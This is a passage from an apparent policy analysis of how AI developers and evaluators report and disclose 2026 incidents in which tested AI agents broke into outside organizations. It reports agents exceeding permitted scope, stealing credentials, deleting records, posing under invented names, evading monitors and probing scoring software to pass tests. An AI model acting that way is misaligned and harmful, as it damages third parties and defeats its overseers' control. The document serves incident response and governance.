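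The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the act, sets a deadline for the first report according to the harm:

| Serious incident involving | First report due after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
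| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The Hugging Face intrusion fits the five-day category well, which would have made OpenAI's report due on July 25. But Article 3 doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer could argue that a breach counts only if it also leads to one of the four listed results.

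The European report is far more informative than California's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), it has to include a timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. Developers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also have to give outsiders a clear way to report incidents, which an organization could use if it found suspicious entries in its logs. The AI Office would learn from the developer's report who the victim was, but neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the developer to tell the victim.

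Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that haven't signed must still report under Article 55, but its requirement to do so "without undue delay" is much easier to dispute than the Code's five-day deadline. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Does the EU duty cover models before release?

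Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, often of models unavailable outside the company. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. One of the act's recitals (its introductory explanatory notes) also describes model providers' duties as beginning when the model goes on the market. On this reading, a developer doesn't have to report anything an unreleased model does in a test.

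The Commission's 2025 guidelines for these providers, however, suggest that reporting duties can apply before a model's release. They treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and including later development, whether before or after release. The Code commits its signatories to tracking serious incidents over that whole period, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

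Guidelines can't override the act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The texts conflict less if the duty to report begins when a model is put on the market but also covers earlier incidents. Once a developer released a model, it would then have to report a break-in that happened during testing. Models that were never put on the market would still not be covered.

That exception matters a great deal in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available by late July, according to a Politico article quoted in the Assembly's briefing. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market on July 9, Article 2(8) did not exempt tests of it, and OpenAI would have had to report that model's part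 in any serious incident. The company might still have had no duty to report the prototype's larger part.

A second passage in the recital weakens the developer's position because it exempts models used purely for internal processes only if the use doesn't affect people's rights. A prototype that stays inside the company meets that condition, but one that copies strangers' personal data arguably doesn't.

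SB 53 handles this better because its reporting duty doesn't depend on release. Reports must also state whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting laws should focus more on unreleased models, since these will usually be the most capable and may run with the fewest safeguards.

### Tests run by a contractor or a public body

Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires an evaluator that hasn't trained or marketed its own model to report incidents. Irregular and AISI therefore don't have to report an incident under either law, however serious it is. The duty to report falls on the model's developer, even when someone else designed the test, ran it and found the problem.

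The developer's deadline starts when the developer itself discovers the incident. If a contracted evaluator finds a reportable incident on May 1 and tells the developer on June 15, California's 15 days end on June 30, two months after the evaluator found it. If the evaluator never tells the developer, no deadline starts. The notification terms in the evaluator's contract are therefore important, because any duty to tell the developer has to come from them.

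Irregular's incidents show another weakness in this arrangement. A law that required only the developers to report would produce four separate accounts, each about one company's model, and none from Irregular, which was best placed to see that the four cases were connected and could explain how.

AISI is part of a government, but telling it about an incident doesn't satisfy a duty to report to another government. If the agent's code had injured someone, Anthropic would still have had to report the injury to California within 15 days of learning about it. The fourth kind of incident applies especially poorly to tests run by outside evaluators, because it covers deception aimed at the developer's controls. An agent that deceived AISI's monitors in the same way would arguably fall outside the definition.

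Hochul's signing memorandum for the RAISE Act lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated party has modified the model (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A developer reporting on someone else's test could reasonably do the same, as long as it also says who has the missing logs.

### What the authorities were told in 2026

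GovAI, an AI governance research group, reports in its September policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. This doesn't settle the argument about unreleased models, because a company can notify a regulator while denying that it had to. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. Anthropic itself told the US government about the visa applications its agents had submitted to the State Department, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

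It is harder to tell whether anyone has filed a report under SB 53, because the reports are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The first official evidence should come in the Office of Emergency Services' annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the summary as due on January 1, 2027. It will be anonymous and aggregated, so an affected organization probably won't recognize its own case.

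State attorneys general acted without waiting for a report. A group of them wrote to OpenAI on August 3 about warning signs inside the company before the intrusion, as the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Investigators can demand internal records, from which the state would learn much more than from the short statement SB 53 requires.

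In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. No statute requires this yet, and an official is still designing the reporting process. Remedying the harm would usually mean contacting the victim, so this demand comes closer than the state laws to what an affected organization needs.

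The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary too, but its definition is much broader than California's. As Hoefer explains, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The Hugging Face intrusion clearly qualifies, and AISI's case probably does too, because the agent went outside its permitted scope. The shared-name break-in is less certain to qualify, because the agent had instructions to attack a company by that name and the connection it used was already open.

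### Proposals since July

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that compromises a third party's security and data. That change would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, the PyPI package and Anthropic's other break-ins. It might still not cover AISI's case, since the maintainer stopped the attack before it compromised the project.

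In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include expanded incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. They are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

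The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would introduce federal reporting of serious incidents and override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill does not make the second part depend on the first. If a court struck down the federal duties, the states' rules would still be overridden, with nothing to replace them.

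Other proposals would require more companies to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such a model may need far less computing power than SB 53's definition requires, in which case nobody would have to report what it did.

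GovAI recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious cases. It would also require better ways of attributing agents. Neither its seven recommendations nor the governor's announcement includes a duty to tell the affected organization. Arnold and Llerena come closer, suggesting that governments should be able to pass information to vulnerable companies. This would help a victim only after the report reached an official who knew whom to contact.

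### How low the threshold should be

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the current one produces reports when they are least needed, since a government would learn of 50 deaths without hearing from the developer. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until somebody has investigated it, and that the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. Other industries learn a good deal from close calls, which is why *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, as well as those that did.

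The usual objection to a reporting duty is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. This objection is strong against a vague rule about suspicious behavior, but weak against a rule based on unauthorized access to somebody else's systems. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. A duty to report every break-in at an outside organization would have produced four reports from them, while a duty to report every run with signs of internet access could have produced up to 9.2 million, most of them presumably about harmless runs.

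A more serious worry is that companies will stop looking for incidents. Under all these laws, the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it, so a developer that never searches its transcripts never has to report. Anthropic searched voluntarily and found four break-ins. If each one had brought a fine or a lawsuit, the next company's lawyers might advise against searching. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what engineers knew and when would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

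American aviation reduced this problem with a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots and others send their reports to NASA, which doesn't punish anyone, and the review *AI incident reporting* links the system's success to that design. GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The protection should cover the act of reporting, not the break-in itself. Otherwise, an affected organization could lose its claim for damages because the developer reported the break-in promptly.

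However, protection alone won't make a reluctant company search its records. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies will have a reason to do it badly or skip it. They would have the same reason to neglect transcript reviews. A law with a lower threshold would need to require developers to keep their records and search them after every high-risk test, so that they no longer benefited from not knowing about a break-in.

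Reporting deadlines can vary with urgency. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice, with details to follow, when a full report would interfere with the response, and periodic reports for less urgent matters. A break-in at an outside organization could require notice within 72 hours, while near misses could go into an anonymous quarterly summary. California could also add questions to its form asking which organizations the agent reached and when the developer told them. The second question would give developers a strong reason to tell those organizations before filing the report.

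## Telling the affected organizations and the public

Few laws require a developer to contact the organization its agent broke into, and there was no common standard to follow in 2026, so developers and evaluators largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when. In August, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the research group Institute for Security and Technology (IST), treated disclosure standards as an open question. OpenAI promised that month to establish clearer notification processes for tests run by outside evaluators.

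A sensible order is to stop the runs, preserve the records, identify the owner of the system the agent reached, and find a security contact. The next steps are to tell the owner, then any platforms in between, then the other developers that used the same test. Different people can work on several of these steps at once, but publication should come last because criminals could also learn from it which systems might be vulnerable.

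### Stopping the runs and saving the evidence

Stopping the run that caused the harm isn't enough, because the same model may be running in other tests and other models may be attempting the same test. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by July 23, but on July 29 it shut down one more version, which had been used little. Its responders also had to remove what the agents had left on its systems, including 22 administrator accounts.

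Cleaning up too early can destroy the evidence that shows which organizations to notify. If OpenAI had deleted the files in the Organization 1 account without saving them first, it would have lost its best clue to the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluator should also suspend automatic deletion of its own records and restrict access to the transcripts.

### Reaching the owner

The company listed for an internet address may only be renting the machine to someone else. In the Modal case, the customer whose container the agent took over needed a warning, and so did Modal, which had to check its own platform.

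The evaluator also has to decide who counts as affected. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems, but Anthropic's July count of three affected organizations included only one from this incident, the security company whose credentials the agent had used. Anyone else who had run the package had reason to check for stolen credentials.

Many larger organizations publish a security contact in a file on their website called security.txt. A small firm may not have one, in which case the evaluator can phone the firm's main number or ask its hosting company to pass on a message. Emailing a mailbox on the compromised system is risky because another intruder may be reading it.

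When a stranger writes to say that their AI has broken into the recipient's database, the message looks much like a scam. In AISI's case, the agent had emailed the project's maintainers under invented names, so the maintainers had good reason to distrust the next unexpected message, even a genuine one from AISI. A phone call followed by a short written notice is more convincing than an email alone. The notice shouldn't contain links, and it should invite the recipient to call back on a number listed on the sender's public website. The sender shouldn't ask for a confidentiality agreement or a promise not to sue before giving the warning.

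### Telling platforms and other developers

Besides contacting its users, a platform can help remove what an agent left behind, as GitHub did for AISI. But a platform may delete an offending account as soon as it hears about it, so the evaluator should first ask the platform to save the account's records.

Other developers need a warning because their models may have done the same thing. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. AISI found its incident on July 28 but didn't tell OpenAI until August 3, the day before publication. OpenAI's model took only two of the unsanctioned actions, so AISI may have identified those late in its review. Even so, a brief warning on the first day would have let OpenAI check what the same model was doing in other tests.

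When models from several developers attack one company, someone should combine the findings. Otherwise the affected company may get several calls about what sounds like the same break-in, each covering only one model's actions. The company that built the test is usually best placed to do this because it knows which developers used the test.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

| Case | Developer or evaluator found out | Told the affected organizations | Told others involved | Went public | Days from finding out to going public |
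|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Alert on July 19; link found July 20 | July 20, 1 day after the alert | JFrog, the server software's maker, from July 6 | July 21 | 2 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | July 24 | July 27, after 3 days; one still unreached on July 30 | Irregular, July 27 | July 30 | 6 |
| AISI's test | July 28 | By August 4, within 7 days | OpenAI, August 3 | August 4 | 7 |
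| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | July 29, from Irregular | By August 4, within 6 days | Not reported | August 4 | 6 |
| Meta's model in Irregular's test | Late July, from Irregular | Not reported | Not reported | August 5 | About a week |
| Google's model in Irregular's tests | Late July, from Irregular | Not reported | Not reported | September 18 | About 7 weeks |

OpenAI's disclosure was easier than Anthropic's because Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion and had a security team working on it. Anthropic had to contact companies that had noticed nothing. It found its cases on a Friday and called the companies the following Monday. Three days is short compared with the months that had passed since April, but if Anthropic had called on Friday, the companies could have changed the stolen passwords before the weekend.

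Google disclosed the break-ins publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Willison, Google hadn't thought they warranted disclosure because its model had done no harm and had stopped by itself. That is a decent reason to keep an announcement short but a weak reason not to make one, because other evaluators could have learned from both the intrusions and the model's decisions to stop.

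In several other cases, outside researchers told the public before the developer did. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026) reported findings by researchers who had traced the agents' messages across the web. The activity was closer to spam than to hacking, but the owners of those sites still had to clean it up. The hacking attempts on Library and Archives Canada took place in May and June and became public at the end of September. According to *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive* (Constantin, 2026), Canada had seen no breach and OpenAI was reviewing the findings.

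The October events involving Trajectory Labs don't fit the table's sequence, because the affected organization, Epoch AI, published its own account. Any affected organization is free to do this, so if a developer delays its announcement, the victim may publish first.

### What to put in a notice

A useful notice gives the recipient enough information to act before the investigation is over.

| Include | How the recipient can use it |
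|---|---|
| Start and end times, in UTC | To find and save the right log entries before they expire |
| Source addresses, including any intermediary's | To search for visits the developer missed |
| Accounts and credentials used | To decide which passwords to change first |
| Data the agent saw, and data it copied | To work out whom to warn |
| Anything the agent added, changed or deleted | To repair records and remove hidden access |
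| What the developer still holds, who has read it and when it will be deleted | To judge the remaining risk and ask for evidence |
| A named person who answers at any hour | To get answers while legal deadlines are running |

The notice should identify a stolen password by its account name, without repeating the password. It should also separate what the developer has confirmed from what it is still checking. Here is a notice for the invented company Calder Fittings:

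> This confirms our phone call at 10 a.m. today, July 27, 2026. On May 1, an AI agent that we were testing entered your production database without permission. We discovered this on July 24. To check that this message is genuine, please call the main number on our website and ask for the security desk. The agent was in the database from 09:12 to 11:47 UTC and connected from 192.0.2.61. It used the account "stock-report", whose password it had guessed. Please change that password now. We have not tried it ourselves. The agent copied 400 customer records containing names, delivery addresses and past orders. Three are pasted below, with the addresses removed, so that you can compare them with your own. The agent also listed the names of 11 other tables, but we see no sign that it opened them. It created an account called "tmp-export", and we have found no other changes. Please save your logs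 before you delete that account. We hold one copy of the records, in a sealed transcript that two of our investigators have read. We will delete the records when you no longer need them as evidence. We do not know whether anyone else used the same password after May 1, and we are still checking other runs of this test. We will write again by July 29, even if we have nothing new. You can reach Dana Whitlock, our incident lead, day or night at 555-0142. The reference for this incident is CF-0501.

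The notice doesn't explain why the agent attacked Calder. People can change their passwords without knowing the reason, and the developer probably doesn't know it yet.

### Speed and accuracy

The first public accounts in 2026 contained mistakes, mostly about the models' motives and the number of incidents. The clearest example is Anthropic's July account. By September, the company had withdrawn its claims about what Claude believed and added a fourth incident. It said its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly.

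Anthropic's July post also didn't mention that the model in the shared-name break-in had deleted records. Anthropic may have told the affected company privately. If it didn't, the company could have spent weeks working with an incomplete database.

OpenAI revised its disclosures too. OpenAI (2026) first described one of the models at Hugging Face as a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for release. On July 28 the company expanded its list of affected parties, adding that agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data, and a few accounts in other evaluations. It was still notifying the owners of the services, who would presumably have to tell the account holders.

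The explanation of the attack took longer to correct. In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. The difference matters to an affected organization because an intruder looking for scoring software may open different files from one looking for answers.

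None of this is a good reason to wait. If OpenAI had said nothing until its technical report on August 26, Anthropic might have started its own search 36 days later, and the companies Anthropic's models had broken into could have gone that much longer without knowing. A short, early announcement with some mistakes was far more useful to those companies than a complete one in late August would have been.

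A developer can avoid many of the mistakes by announcing only what its records show and leaving the explanation for later, though this will frustrate people. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's announcement, AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report but wouldn't give a date. Even the finished report didn't satisfy everyone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that it omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents.

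Corrections also need to be easy to find. OpenAI added dated updates to the top of its original announcement, so anyone following an old link would see them. Anthropic's most important corrections appeared in a separate post. A developer that publishes corrections separately should also mark the original post as corrected.

### What vulnerability disclosure can teach

Security researchers have an established process for reporting software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and publishes when the fix is ready or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps when a maker doesn't respond or a flaw affects several companies, normally allows 45 days.

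OpenAI followed this practice with JFrog, the maker of its package server software, and reported one flaw on July 6. It announced a different flaw on July 21 but didn't name the product until a week later. By then, according to Willison, JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff.

A break-in needs a much faster warning than a software flaw. A secret flaw may do no harm for 90 days if nobody else finds it, but an agent that has copied a password has already exposed it, so the owner should hear within hours. In vulnerability disclosure, the publication deadline puts pressure on a software maker that might ignore the problem. After a break-in, the deadline is often needed to put pressure on the developer that caused it, who has the strongest reason to delay.

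#### When the owner doesn't answer

When a developer can't reach the owner of an affected system, it can ask a national response team for help, much as software researchers turn to a coordinator when a maker doesn't reply. Most countries have such a team, which warns organizations about attacks and knows whom to call at hosting companies and internet providers. CISA does this work in the US, and the National Cyber Security Centre does it in the UK. AISI recommended the Centre's free warning service after its own incident. NIS2 requires every EU member state to have at least one response team.

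A small business may also be more willing to believe its own government than an AI company it has never dealt with. When Anthropic published its July account, it had been trying to reach one organization for three days, though it didn't explain how. After the first day, it could reasonably have asked a national team for help while it kept trying to make contact itself. By September it had notified everyone affected.

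These teams may be busy with larger attacks, and they generally can't force a small company to act on a warning. CISA can subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable systems, but only for critical infrastructure. Involving a government also identifies the victim without its consent, so the developer should send only the address, the time and a brief description, and leave out any copied data.

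If nobody can find the owner, the developer can ask the hosting company to pass on the warning. It should also ask the host to try to contact the customer before shutting down the system. Otherwise a shop that never noticed the break-in might first learn of it when its website disappears.

### Whether to name the victims

Naming an affected organization lets its customers and partners check whether the break-in affected them too. It can also attract other intruders before the organization has fixed the weakness, and it embarrasses a company that did nothing to invite the attack. In its July account, Anthropic did not name any of the organizations, and it withheld most of the transcripts to protect their identities. It promised to release only the transcript from the PyPI incident, lightly redacted.

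Leaving out a name often won't keep it secret for long. Anthropic left the State Department's name out of its October account, but The New York Times had published the name by about the end of that day, as Willison's list shows. Even a developer that intends to leave out the organization's name should therefore warn the organization before publishing and agree with it on the wording.

A reasonable default is to let the affected organization decide whether it is named publicly. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI named the company, so naming it revealed little. Naming an organization without its consent is easier to justify when it refuses to warn outsiders who are in danger, such as users of its platform whose passwords are exposed. Even then, the developer should first try to warn those users directly or through a regulator.

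Reviewers and journalists face the same choice. Wijk and colleagues left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to select transcripts, because those terms mentioned outside services not yet publicly connected to the incident. The omission protected those services but made the search harder for outsiders to check.

### Irregular's silence

A contractor may know about victims of several clients' models but have promised each client confidentiality. On August 7, Martin reported that Irregular wouldn't say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and there were "no current open issues", but wouldn't clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or break-ins the public didn't know about.

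Constantin recounts that a fourth client, Google, had known since late July. Irregular later said that, out of respect for its customers' processes, it had waited to publish its own account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. It also said it had made sure that the affected parties knew.

Irregular had good reasons not to name Google. Developers give evaluators access to unreleased models on condition of confidentiality, and an evaluator that reveals a client's problems may not get to test the client's next model. If the victims had already been warned, withholding Google's name did them less harm.

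These reasons justify withholding a name, but they don't justify refusing to say whether there were more cases. Other evaluators and officials were trying to judge how common such break-ins were, and they had an incomplete count for about six more weeks. Giving the number of clients might have helped reporters guess who the fourth one was, since few companies train models of this kind. That seems a minor drawback, especially since reporters found out anyway.

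A contract could settle this in advance. It could require immediate notice to victims even if everything else is confidential, give the developer 30 days to make its own announcement, and then let the evaluator publish the cause and the number of developers without naming them. Under such a clause, Irregular could have disclosed that there was a fourth client by August 30 at the latest, 19 days before Google confirmed its cases. The evaluator could also give journalists this information without asking its clients for permission.

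### What independent reviewers could see

Outsiders usually cannot check a developer's announcement. Wijk and colleagues set out in unusual detail the terms of the METR and Redwood Research review of the Hugging Face incident. They saw the transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and the contents of the agents' main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

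They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for any further data. They also couldn't question the model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents received
- what the agents did, in order
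- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the design of ExploitGym contributed

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its repair plans and the full extent of the security breach. It also excluded the earlier activity during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and whether agents had used the message board to hack anyone besides Hugging Face.

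That last exclusion matters most to other possible victims, because it meant the reviewers didn't check whether OpenAI had identified and notified everyone whose systems its agents had reached. Under a future agreement, reviewers could compare the outside systems in the transcripts with the developer's list of organizations it has notified. They could do this confidentially and publish only whether the list was complete.

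OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report had more than 100. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said they had felt pressure because a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

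METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader in some respects and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI also planned a review by METR, but the two were still working out its scope when AISI published its account in August.
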